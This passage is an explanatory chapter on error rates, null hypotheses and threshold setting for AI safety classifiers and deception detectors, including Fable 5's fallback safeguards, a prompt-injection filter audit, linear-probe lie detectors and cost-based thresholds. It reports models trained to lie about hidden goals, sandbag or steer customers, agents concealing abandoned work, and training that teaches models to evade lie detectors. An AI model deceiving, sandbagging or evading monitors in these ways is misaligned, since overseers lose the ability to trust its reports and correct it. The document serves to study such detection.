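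C(n, k) (1 − α)ᵏ αⁿ⁻ᵏ + C(n, k + 1) (1 − α)ᵏ⁺¹ αⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ + … + (1 − α)ⁿ

This sum is the binomial probability that at least k of the n requests fall below the score that a share α of all harmless requests exceed. Each request does so with probability 1 − α. The threshold is too low only if it falls below that score, which requires at least k of the requests to fall below it too. The algorithm therefore selects the smallest k for which the sum is at most δ.

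The highest possible threshold is the top score in the sample, where k equals n and the sum reduces to (1 − α)ⁿ. If even this exceeds delta, the sample is too small for any threshold. The minimum sample is therefore

n ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α)

This is the formula for the number of clean trials in a capability test, with delta in place of the significance level. If alpha and delta are both 5 percent, the developer needs 59 harmless requests. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 0.05 percent with the same delta, the developer needs 5,990.

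With the minimum sample of 59 requests, the threshold is the highest of the 59 scores, and the true false-alarm rate averages about 1.7 percent, well below the 5 percent the developer was willing to accept. The classifier is therefore very lenient and misses more harmful requests than necessary. With 1,000 requests, the threshold is the 962nd lowest score, so 38 requests score above it, and the average false-alarm rate rises to 3.9 percent.

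### Limiting misses instead

The algorithm also works with the labels swapped. A developer who scores a sample of harmful requests can guarantee a limit on misses, which are the Type I errors when the null hypothesis is that a request is unsafe. To keep the miss rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, the developer needs at least 299 harmful requests.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general method. The developer lists the settings it would consider, such as pairs of thresholds for requests and answers, and tests each one separately. The null hypothesis is that the setting's error rate is above the limit, and the developer may use only the settings for which it can reject that hypothesis. If the error is a miss, the developer therefore treats every setting as unsafe unless the data give enough evidence to reject the null hypothesis.

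Suppose the limit on misses is 5 percent, the developer has 300 harmful requests, and it accepts a 5 percent chance of choosing a bad threshold. An exact binomial test then rejects the null hypothesis for any single threshold that misses at most eight of the 300. The developer starts with the strictest threshold, which flags almost everything, and relaxes it step by step until a threshold fails. It then uses the last one that passed, which has the fewest false alarms of those that passed. The developer doesn't need to correct for multiple testing, because it can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent.

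For a single score and a single threshold, this gives the same answer as Tong and colleagues' algorithm with the labels swapped. *Learn then Test* can also handle several thresholds at once, or limits on misses and false alarms together. If no setting passes, the developer's data cannot support the guarantee. Here, for example, no threshold could pass with fewer than 59 harmful requests.

The main difficulty is finding the harmful requests. Almost all ordinary traffic is harmless, so a large service can quickly collect 5,990 harmless requests with hardly any checking. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, finding 299 harmful requests means checking about 30 million. The developer could narrow the search with an existing classifier, but the sample would then leave out the harmful requests that this classifier misses.

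A monitoring method that Anthropic uses alongside its blocking classifiers has this problem. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have the model assess the safety of each conversation after it responds. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the method flags 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. Neither figure includes harmful conversations that both the method and the classifier miss. Some may exist, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

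Developers can write harmful requests or pay testers to write them, but these are not a random sample of what real adversaries send. The 2025 automated test included 5,681 harmful attempts of kinds the classifiers were not trained on, all aimed at the same ten questions. With the correction Kaur uses for families of similar prompts, a correlation of 0.1 among attempts at the same question would make the full set equivalent to about 98 independent attempts.

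Adversaries also react to the classifier. Both algorithms guarantee an error rate only for requests that resemble the calibration sample. Most harmless users do not rewrite their requests to get a particular score, so last month's harmless traffic is a fair guide to next month's. But people with harmful aims look for requests that score low and share what works, so the miss rate can rise after the developer has measured it.

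This gives developers a practical reason to limit false alarms first, since that is the limit they can verify, but it does not show that false alarms are the more important error. A developer that worries more about misses but cannot measure them well can instead lower the threshold far enough to block many requests that are probably harmless, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.

### Claude Fable 5

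Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which METR had tested, but with stronger safeguards for general use. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user got a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but that most requests about biology and chemistry would fall back to the older model. It said it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious and that they were stricter than ideal.

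Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the reasoning for cybersecurity. The company sets its classifiers to flag some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. As a result, a request "has to look very clearly safe" to pass. This is close to a null hypothesis that the request is unsafe, because the classifiers block ambiguous requests by default. Anthropic used this strict default for a few topics and a lenient one for the rest. The average across sessions could stay low because most sessions involve none of the restricted topics.

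Complaints began within days. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the older model. Users objected even more strongly to a hidden safeguard. When a request concerned the development of frontier language models, Anthropic made Fable 5 less effective without telling the user. Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the apology and the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and that this takes time, while a hidden one could be narrower and have "very few false positives". Outsiders could not check this claim, because users cannot report a false alarm they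 never see.

On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. It said weaker models could do everything the researchers had got Fable 5 to do, but it still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It restored access on July 1. The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, so the company accepted more false alarms in response to one publicized miss.

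In August, by contrast, Anthropic made its biology safeguards less restrictive. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company had launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's constitution with expert advice and retrained it, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its own testing. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to the newer Claude Opus 5.

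A better classifier or a more lenient threshold could cut fallbacks by 85 percent, but the more lenient threshold would also increase misses. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, the strictest threshold gave 63 percent false alarms and 1 percent misses. Raising the threshold until false alarms fell by 85 percent would increase misses to about 25 percent. To keep misses at 1 percent, the classifier would have to separate the two groups much better, with average scores 3.6 apart instead of 2. The retraining was meant to improve the classifier in this way. In the announcement, Anthropic says about misses only that it verified that the new version "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and for biology research with both good and bad uses.

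Anthropic's other announcements report on misses in particular tests. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 complied with none of an outside partner's single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, and that a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no general way round the safeguards. The 99 percent figure from June applies to one technique. None of these results gives the share of real users' harmful requests that the classifiers miss, before or after the August change.

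The false-alarm rate also depends on what the company means to block. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. It intends to block "high-risk dual use" requests, such as those for penetration testing, in which a professional tries to break into a client's systems with permission. In a document on the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". Blocking an authorized tester does not count as a false alarm under this definition, even though the tester meant no harm. A company could therefore lower its reported false-alarm rate by adding topics to the list it intends to block, without answering any more requests.

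According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model produces any output, so a user whose harmless biology question is wrongly blocked at that stage still pays for it. Anthropic does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and it limits the charge to the kinds of classifier with the lowest false-positive rates.

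### Counting referrals as blocks or passes

A fallback is neither a refusal nor a normal answer from the model the user chose, so anyone who reports an error rate or a test score has to decide how to count it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how this affected independent tests of Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests automatically. In the API, which most evaluators use, the same flag produced a refusal unless the evaluator had turned on the fallback.

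On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18 percent with the fallback and 55.56 percent with refusals counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. The two scores can differ only on refused questions, so the classifiers must have flagged at least 37 percent of these harmless questions. Yet the model's score on Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, so the average didn't show the damage in one field, as also happened with the chemists in 2025.

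Other evaluators separated the tasks by which model answered. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it completed alone, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6 percent of the tasks that the safeguards diverted to it. The combined pass rate was 22.0 percent. A customer deciding whether to buy access needs this combined rate, while an evaluator who wants to know what Fable 5 can do needs the rate for the tasks it completed alone.

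When we count misses, a fallback to a weaker model is a successful block only if that model cannot give much harmful help. Anthropic chose Opus 5 as the fallback for biology on the ground that it lacks Fable 5's level of ability in that field. That claim requires showing that a capability is absent, which capability tests have trouble doing.

Referring cases to a human reviewer can change the reported error rates even more. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited their own filter, which screens text for malicious instructions before an AI agent reads it. The filter can allow a text, block it, or refer it to a person. They ran it on 3,479 malicious and 1,521 harmless texts, once alone and once with a language model reviewing some of the doubtful cases.

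| Version | How referrals count | False alarms | Misses | Share of texts referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | As blocks | 11.70% | 5.23% | 68.5% |
| Filter alone | As passes | 1.51% | 99.20% | 68.5% |
| With language model | As blocks | 11.70% | 5.23% | 38.6% |
| With language model | As passes | 4.73% | 57.72% | 38.6% |

The filter by itself looks like a good detector if referrals count as blocks, but if they count as passes, it has very few false alarms and stops almost nothing. A careless or dishonest report could combine the 1.51 percent false-alarm rate with the 5.23 percent miss rate, although no single way of counting gives both. The first and third rows have the same false-alarm and miss rates even though the language model turned 1,492 referrals into blocks, so error rates counted this way don't show what the language model contributed.

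The 1.51 percent is also a poor measure of the detector. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş traced all 23 wrongly blocked texts to a component meant for checking outputs, which their software had mistakenly run on the inputs. One of the 23 was a question about resetting a forgotten password.

Which pair of rates applies depends on whether the software holds a text back until someone reviews it. If it does, harmless users face the 11.70 percent rate, and some wait a long time because few organisations have the staff to review two-thirds of their traffic. If it doesn't, almost every malicious instruction reaches the agent before anyone reviews it.

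## Deception detectors and the presumption of honesty

Two AI models can give the same answer when only one of them is lying. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked two models about a hidden goal that only one of them had, and both denied having it. A classifier that reads only the text cannot tell these denials apart. Many researchers therefore build detectors that use the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

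### How a probe produces a score

A language model splits text into tokens and processes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has a vector h of several thousand numbers for each token. A linear probe turns one of these vectors into a score:

s = w · h + b

Researchers find the weights w and the constant b by running a logistic regression on examples labelled honest or deceptive, so that the deceptive ones get higher scores. The language model does not change. Researchers usually score a whole response by averaging the scores of its tokens or taking the highest.

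The training examples determine what the probe detects. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced an influential method in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). The model processes the same factual statement twice, once after being told to pretend to be an honest person and once after being told to pretend to be a deceptive one. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) that the training leaves out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe gets "The blue whale is the" without the word that makes it true or false. The probe learns to tell the two instructions apart, and researchers hope that these instructions produce the same internal difference as real honesty and deception.

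The tester then needs a threshold. A common method is to score a set of ordinary responses, assume they are honest, and pick the threshold that 1 percent of them exceed. This makes honesty the null hypothesis, with an alpha of 1 percent, and puts no limit on how many lies pass. A tester whose null hypothesis was deception would set the threshold from a sample of lies instead.

### Statements, runs and models

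A tester can use a probe to judge one statement, an agent's whole run, or the model itself. The corresponding safe nulls are that the statement is honest, that nothing in the run is deceptive, and that the model is not hiding anything. An error rate measured for one does not carry over to the others. *AgentDecept* reports false alarms per turn but detection per run. Its runs average 16 turns, so a 2 percent false alarm rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 28 percent of honest runs if turns were independent.

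To test whole models, researchers use "model organisms", which are models they have trained to have a bad trait. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) made 13 that lie about a hidden behaviour or belief, such as underperforming on mathematics questions asked in English. Even a detector that caught all 13 could still miss up to 21 percent of such models, by the formula for clean trials in a capability test. The formula treats the 13 as independent, but they all come from two closely related base models.

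How a test performs on honest models matters too. The simplest test is to ask a model whether it has a hidden trait, but Cooney and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model, confessed to traits it had never learned. For each of four traits, it confessed in response to seven or eight of 40 questions, while two Qwen models confessed in response to at most one.

### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

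Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores for individual tokens, although the probe judges whole responses by their average score. With the threshold corrected, detection on a role-playing test fell from 96 to 73.2 percent. Since fewer deceptive responses exceeded the corrected threshold, it must have been higher than the original one. The original threshold therefore flagged more than 1 percent of ordinary responses, so the Type I error rate was above its stated limit.

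The probe did much worse on models trained to lie than on models instructed to lie. Its median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses passed, fell from 0.85 to 0.52. Guessing would give 0.5. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 1 percent, the probe would have caught only about 5 percent of the trained models' lies.

Hollinsworth and colleagues then tried far more training data and larger probes. Their data set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts, each labelled by whether it contains a "knowing falsehood", a statement the model believes to be false. About three-quarters of the transcripts are existing conversations with an added follow-up question, such as whether the assistant answered accurately, and a "Yes" or "No" reply. The earlier answer and the follow-up reply can each be honest or deceptive, and all four combinations appear, so a probe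 cannot succeed just by treating "No" as a sign of lying.

A lie detector can also detect sabotage with the same method. After each step of an agent's work, the researchers insert a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" If the agent has been working on a secret side task, "No" is a lie, so they compare the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No".

Hollinsworth and colleagues mainly report their results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of deceptive items caught against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive item scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

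On two tests of sabotage by agents, the best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that monitored only the agents' visible actions. Despite these small differences in AUROC, at a 1 percent false-alarm rate the best probe for the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor using Kimi K3.

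AUROC can hide such differences because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all honest items. A tester with a safe null and an alpha of 1 percent uses only the part of the curve where the false-alarm rate is 1 percent or less. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, the AUROC is 0.92, yet the detector catches only 37 percent of unsafe items at a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

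*AgentDecept* has a more extreme case. Its probe for falsification (an explicit false claim in an agent's report) has an AUROC of 0.979. A combined detector uses separate probes for falsification, concealment and evasive wording, and raises the alarm if any of them does.

| False-alarm rate per neutral turn | Falsification runs caught (of 37) | Runs with any of the three caught (of 39) |
|---|---|---|
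| 1% | 7 (18.9%) | 7 (17.9%) |
| 2% | 21 (56.8%) | 14 (35.9%) |
| 5% | 37 (100%) | 29 (74.4%) |

Thirty of the 37 falsification runs have top scores between the 95th and 99th percentiles of neutral turns. They outscore almost all honest turns, which explains the high AUROC, but fall just short of a threshold that only 1 percent of neutral turns exceed. The sample is also small, so with seven of 37 runs caught, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 35 percent.

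This probe reads the activations of a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rather than those of the Google Gemini model that wrote the report. The researchers replayed the Gemini models' transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash to get these activations. An AI auditor labeled each report by comparing it with the record of what the agent had done. The probe may therefore detect that a report contradicts the record, but it cannot show what the Gemini model intended.

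### Lie detectors used in training

In the experiments so far, the model could not adapt to the detector. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied what happens when a developer uses a lie detector while training the model.

The researchers built a data set of 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer, and trained a probe on 5 percent of it to detect lies. They then used the probe to simulate how reviewers would label the rest. Answers that the probe flags go to an expensive reviewer who recognises lies, while the others go to cheap reviewers, who prefer a lie that they do not notice. A truthful answer earns a reward of 1, an unflagged lie 2 and a flagged lie −1. Under the formula that converts these rewards into preferences, reviewers choose an unflagged lie over the truth 73 percent of the time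 and a flagged lie 12 percent of the time. The model then learns from these preferences, so lies that the probe misses earn it the most reward.

If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie picked at random earns an average reward of 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, which is less than the reward for the truth whenever t is above one third. But in experiments with GRPO, a training method in which the model tries out its own answers and learns which ones earn the most, over 85 percent of the trained model's answers were deceptive once the detection rate fell below about 75 percent. GRPO reinforces the lies the detector misses, so the average for a random lie does not apply. In one run with a detection rate of 57 percent, 93 percent of the answers were lies, compared with 8 percent in a run with a detection rate of 95 percent.

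The outcome also depended on the training method. With DPO, which learns only from fixed pairs of answers, fewer than 25 percent of answers were deceptive at realistic detection rates. A stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model also made honesty more likely. Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector in training only if it catches more than 90 percent of lies on relevant data, and keeping a separate detector out of training to check whether the model is evading the first.

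They also note that false alarms cost money, which gives developers a reason to keep them rare and accept a lower detection rate. Their detector had a detection rate of about 91 percent at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and about 68 percent at 0.1 percent. Tightening the limit on false alarms tenfold thus moved the detector from the range where training produced honest models to the range where training could produce evasive ones. With a safe null, the tester limits false alarms first and accepts the resulting detection rate, but here that rate determined what the model learned.

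In a follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) instead fixed the detection rate, as a tester would if deception were the null hypothesis. They set thresholds that caught between 60 and 99 percent of lies and reported the resulting false alarms. At 99 percent, undetected lies made up 34 percent of answers from a trained model with 1 billion parameters and 14 percent from one with 405 billion. Both figures are far above 1 percent because the 99 percent detection rate applied to lies in the original data, and the trained models produced different lies. When the detector's training data did not match the conversations used to train the model, keeping the detection rate high could raise false alarms to impractical levels.

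The same researchers report no statistically significant increase in deception when they removed the expensive reviewers and rejected flagged answers instead. Results at lower detection rates varied widely between runs, so they are only weak evidence that removing the reviewers does no harm at those rates.

### The labelling problem

All of these rates depend on correct labels. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers cannot yet label examples of strategic deception with confidence, where strategic deception means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Chughtai also worked on the 2025 probe.

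Strategic deception is hard to tell from a reflex. If researchers train a model to give wrong answers to users named Alice, it may have learned only a response to the name, much as an opossum plays dead when threatened. To show that the behaviour is strategic, they would have to vary what the user seems to believe and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

A model may also say something false because it is playing a role, and like an actor speaking lines, it may not be trying to fool anyone. In one scenario from the honesty test MASK, the model plays a guard at a secret facility under the White House who has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a scene from a story, describing the guard's posture and expression between lines of dialogue. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect such instructions in real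 use, most found them much less plausible than instructions taken from real products. Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them.

Instructions can also change what the model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning and stopped only when confronted with strong evidence or unusual prompts. If it believed the claim, it was not lying, but a researcher who knew its real identity would naturally label the answer a lie.

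The obvious remedies only partly help. Researchers can look for lies that the model plans openly in its written reasoning, but this method mislabels as honest every lie the model tells without writing out a plan. They can train a false belief into a model and then train it to deny that belief, but they still have to check that the model holds the belief. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple lies may work on strategic ones, but they object that nobody can currently test whether it does.

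### The examples each null needs

A tester who takes safety as the null hypothesis needs examples of every kind of honest response the detector will be used on, including role-play and sincere error. According to Natarajan and colleagues, probes of the 2025 type often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive. Suppose 5 percent of honest responses are role-play, and the probe flags 30 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. The overall false-alarm rate would be about 2.5 percent, but a tester whose sample had no role-play would have measured 1 percent. Sincere errors matter because a probe may partly respond to whether a statement is true. A model that misremembers a date is not lying, so its mistake belongs among the honest examples.

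A tester whose null hypothesis is "unsafe" needs examples of lies that represent the dangerous ones, and these are much harder to get. In *AgentDecept*, the most deceptive of nine models was judged deceptive in 114 runs and Claude Opus 5 in none of 472, even though the tasks pressured the models to mislead the user. Researchers therefore rely on lies that they have instructed or trained models to tell. If those are easier to detect than spontaneous lies, a threshold based on them will pass too many spontaneous lies as honest, and the measured miss rate will be lower than the true one.

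A probe's accuracy depends heavily on the type of lie. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) applied one linear probe to several types. Its AUROC was 0.84 when a model had instructions to convince the user of something false about itself, but 0.13 when a model denied knowing how to do something hazardous. At 0.13, lies usually score lower than honest answers, so a tester who cleared the lowest scores would clear the lies first. A probe trained on examples from that same test set reached 0.95, so the activations contain usable information, but a probe trained on other lies can give honest answers the higher scores. Natarajan and colleagues also found that no single probe suited all ten of their test sets, and recommend that organisations choose a probe for the kind of deception they most want to catch.

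Some probes are trained on labels that record whether the model was instructed to deceive, not whether it lied. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often such a label matches whether the model lied. If the model lies 5 percent of the time after an honest instruction and 70 percent of the time after a deceptive one, the two match in (0.95 + 0.70)/2, or 82.5 percent, of cases. The paper's control experiment replaced the model's answers with text that made no claim, so no example was a lie. The probes could still distinguish honest from deceptive instructions, so a high AUROC on these labels is not evidence of lie detection.

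Wrong labels and missing examples cause different problems. Suppose a detector's threshold is set to flag the highest-scoring 1 percent of examples labelled honest, but 0.74 percent of all the examples with that label are actually lies with high scores. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that this share of FIBS transcripts is mislabelled, although they used FIBS to train probes, not to set thresholds. The lies would make up about three-quarters of the flagged examples, so the threshold would be too high. The detector would then flag fewer than 1 percent of honest examples and miss more lies.

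Wrong labels have the same effect in reverse with an unsafe null. Cooney and colleagues used an AI model to check one published set of lies, and its labels differed from the published ones for 34 percent of the items. If those items were all honest statements, a tester who required the detector to flag 99 percent of the set would also flag at least 97 percent of the honest statements in it. In both cases the Type I error rate stays within its limit, but the test loses power. If the set lacks a whole kind of example, the error rate can exceed the limit.

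### Knowing falsehoods

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the question of intent by looking only for statements the model believes are false. This excludes sincere errors, and researchers do not have to decide whether a lie is strategic or a reflex. Smith and colleagues considered this approach in 2025 and thought it promising, because a tester could question a model after any suspicious act and check whether it believed its answers were false. The sabotage detector works in roughly this way. Smith and colleagues warned, however, that the problems with role-play and changed beliefs would remain.

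How much remains depends on how the researcher establishes what the model believes. FIBS accepts any of three kinds of evidence:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for the belief, such as the output of a tool.
- The model states the belief when the researcher removes the pressure to say otherwise.
- The model learned from data that it could not have predicted well without the belief.

Evidence from the conversation is the strongest, and nearly all the training transcripts rely on it or on well-known facts. Anyone can use it to check the label, though a model could still treat the conversation as fiction. Removing the pressure to find out what the model believes relies on the model keeping the same belief when the pressure returns, which the Gemini experiment calls into question. The objection about trained-in beliefs applies to evidence from training.

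In the tests on hidden goals, the probes separated true from false denials with an AUROC above 0.90 for five of eight model organisms, most of which came from Cooney and colleagues. For the one that underperforms at mathematics, the AUROC was only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working and that the model may not have believed it had the goal, since the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. This explanation is plausible, but if researchers can explain a miss this way, a miss counts against the detector only when they have independent evidence that the model believed it was lying.

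The definition also excludes true statements that mislead. A user asked an agent in *AgentDecept* to add songs to a playlist and remove others. The agent added the songs, abandoned the removals, and reported only the additions. Concealment of this kind made up 24 percent of the classified deception by Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester who rejects the hypothesis that a report contains a knowing falsehood has therefore not yet rejected the hypothesis that the report is deceptive.

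### What it would take to reject "deceptive"

For a whole model, rejecting the unsafe null would mean showing that a model with a hidden goal would rarely pass the detector. Another experiment shows how this can fail. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. It behaved normally with users on the free tier. When the user appeared to be a business customer, the probe caught 94 percent of the model's false denials at a 2 percent false-alarm rate. The absence of an alarm was then good evidence of honesty, with a likelihood ratio of 0.06/0.98, or about 0.06. When the user appeared to be on the free tier, the probe caught only 2 percent at the same false-alarm rate, so the likelihood ratio was 1 and the absence of an alarm was no evidence of honesty. A developer who tested the model only as a free user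 would have cleared it.

Cooney and colleagues describe what a developer would need to claim, for example, that there is less than a 5 percent chance that a model believes it has a goal of escaping its developer's control. One team would build models that lie, and another would try to catch them without too many false alarms. The developer would then use the detector's miss rate on these models to estimate its miss rate on the real one.

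The team that builds the lying models must prove that the models believe what they deny, which is itself a form of lie detection. The contest can therefore include only lies that some method can already detect. For example, the chain-of-thought judge in Cooney and colleagues' study, which reads a model's written reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the model organisms, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in that reasoning. The developer would also have to show that the real model does not lie more clumsily in tests than in use, and that the contest puts as much pressure on detectors as the training of a leading model does.

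Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. They think detectors could more plausibly help as one of several auditing tools, where a moderate signal is enough. That use fits the null hypothesis that the model is safe, because an alarm gives auditors a reason to investigate, but they cannot treat the absence of an alarm as proof that the model is safe.

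## Setting thresholds by the cost of each error

An AI service makes the same kind of decision about millions of interactions, so its operator can estimate how many are harmful and how bad each kind of mistake is. The operator can then calculate a threshold from these estimates without choosing a null hypothesis.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that an item is harmful given its score, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Flagging the item costs (1 − p) × C_FA on average, because flagging is a mistake only if the item is harmless. Passing it costs p × C_miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

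p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag every item with more than a 1 percent chance of being harmful, even though many of the flagged items will be harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

The costs don't have to be in money, and only their ratio matters. Elkan warns that people often measure them from different baselines. C_FA is the extra cost of flagging a harmless item instead of passing it, and C_miss is the extra cost of passing a harmful item instead of flagging it. If a person reviews every alert, true alerts also take reviewer time, so the operator has to subtract the cost of that time from C_miss.

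Researchers have begun to use the rule in AI systems. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies it to security alerts in place of the usual threshold of 0.5, and *PRISM* (2026) derives a version for an assistant that decides whether to offer unrequested help.

Many detectors produce a score that is not a reliable probability. By Bayes' theorem, however, the odds p/(1 − p) equal the likelihood ratio times the odds given by the base rate. If π is the base rate, the rule becomes: flag when

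likelihood ratio > (C_FA / C_miss) × (1 − π) / π

This is a likelihood-ratio test like the one in the Neyman-Pearson lemma, except that the costs and the base rate, rather than alpha, determine the threshold. The operator doesn't have to call either error Type I, because swapping the labels "safe" and "unsafe" would give the same threshold. There is also no default verdict. When a score is equally probable from a safe and an unsafe item, the operator flags the item only if π × C_miss > (1 − π) × C_FA.

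### The price implied by a significance level

In the earlier example, the scores of safe items average 0 and those of unsafe items average 2. Suppose one item in 10,000 is harmful. A tester whose null hypothesis is that an item is safe, with an alpha of 1 percent, flags scores above 2.33. The likelihood ratio at that threshold is 14.2, so by the cost rule the threshold is best only if a miss is about 700 times as bad as a false alarm (9,999/14.2).

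| Test | Threshold | Likelihood ratio there | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe null, alpha 1% | 2.33 | 14.2 | 700 |
| Safe null, alpha 5% | 1.64 | 3.6 | 2,750 |
| Either null, alpha 16% | 1.00 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Unsafe null, alpha 5% | 0.36 | 0.28 | 36,000 |
| Unsafe null, alpha 1% | −0.33 | 0.07 | 142,000 |

Every fixed alpha thus implies how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, though testers rarely state this ratio. By Neyman's convention, a tester whose null hypothesis is that an item is safe considers the false alarm the more important error. Yet at this base rate, the tester acts as if one miss were as bad as 700 false alarms. If half of all items were harmful, the same threshold would imply that one false alarm is as bad as 14 misses.

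Giving the two error rates equal weight also implies a judgement about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) sets one of its guardrail thresholds with the Youden index, which maximises the sum of the share of harmful items caught and the share of harmless items passed. In the example this gives a threshold of 1.00, so if one item in 10,000 is harmful, a miss would have to be about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm to justify that threshold. Its other threshold is the lowest score of any known harmful example, which allows no misses on those examples, however many false alarms result.

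### False alerts when harm is rare

Suppose a deception detector monitors one million interactions, of which 100 are deceptive. It catches 90 percent of the deceptive ones and has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The operator then gets 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so about 0.89 percent of alerts are correct. An alert is still informative, because the probability of deception without it is only 0.01 percent. Acting on every alert is better than having no detector if a miss is more than about 111 times as harmful as a false alarm.

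The operator can't estimate the base rate from the number of alerts. If the false-alarm rate were 1.01 percent instead of 1 percent, there would be 100 more false alerts, which is more than the total number of true alerts. So someone has to check the alerts, or a random sample of them. If reviewers found 90 real cases among the alerts and the detector catches 90 percent of real cases, the operator could infer that there were about 100 in total.

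Detectors that look good on balanced data can have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80 percent of attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2 percent of runs were attacks. If only 0.1 percent of runs were attacks, 0.4 percent of its alerts would be correct. The share of correct alerts also depends on the kind of harmless run. With 2 percent attacks, it was 11.7 percent if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9 percent if all were hard cases.

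The base rate can also change which detector is better. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), which tests detectors of AI-generated images, an ensemble had a false-positive rate 9.4 times that of a single detector. If 1 percent of images were synthetic, 57 percent of the single detector's alerts would be correct, compared with 13 percent of the ensemble's.

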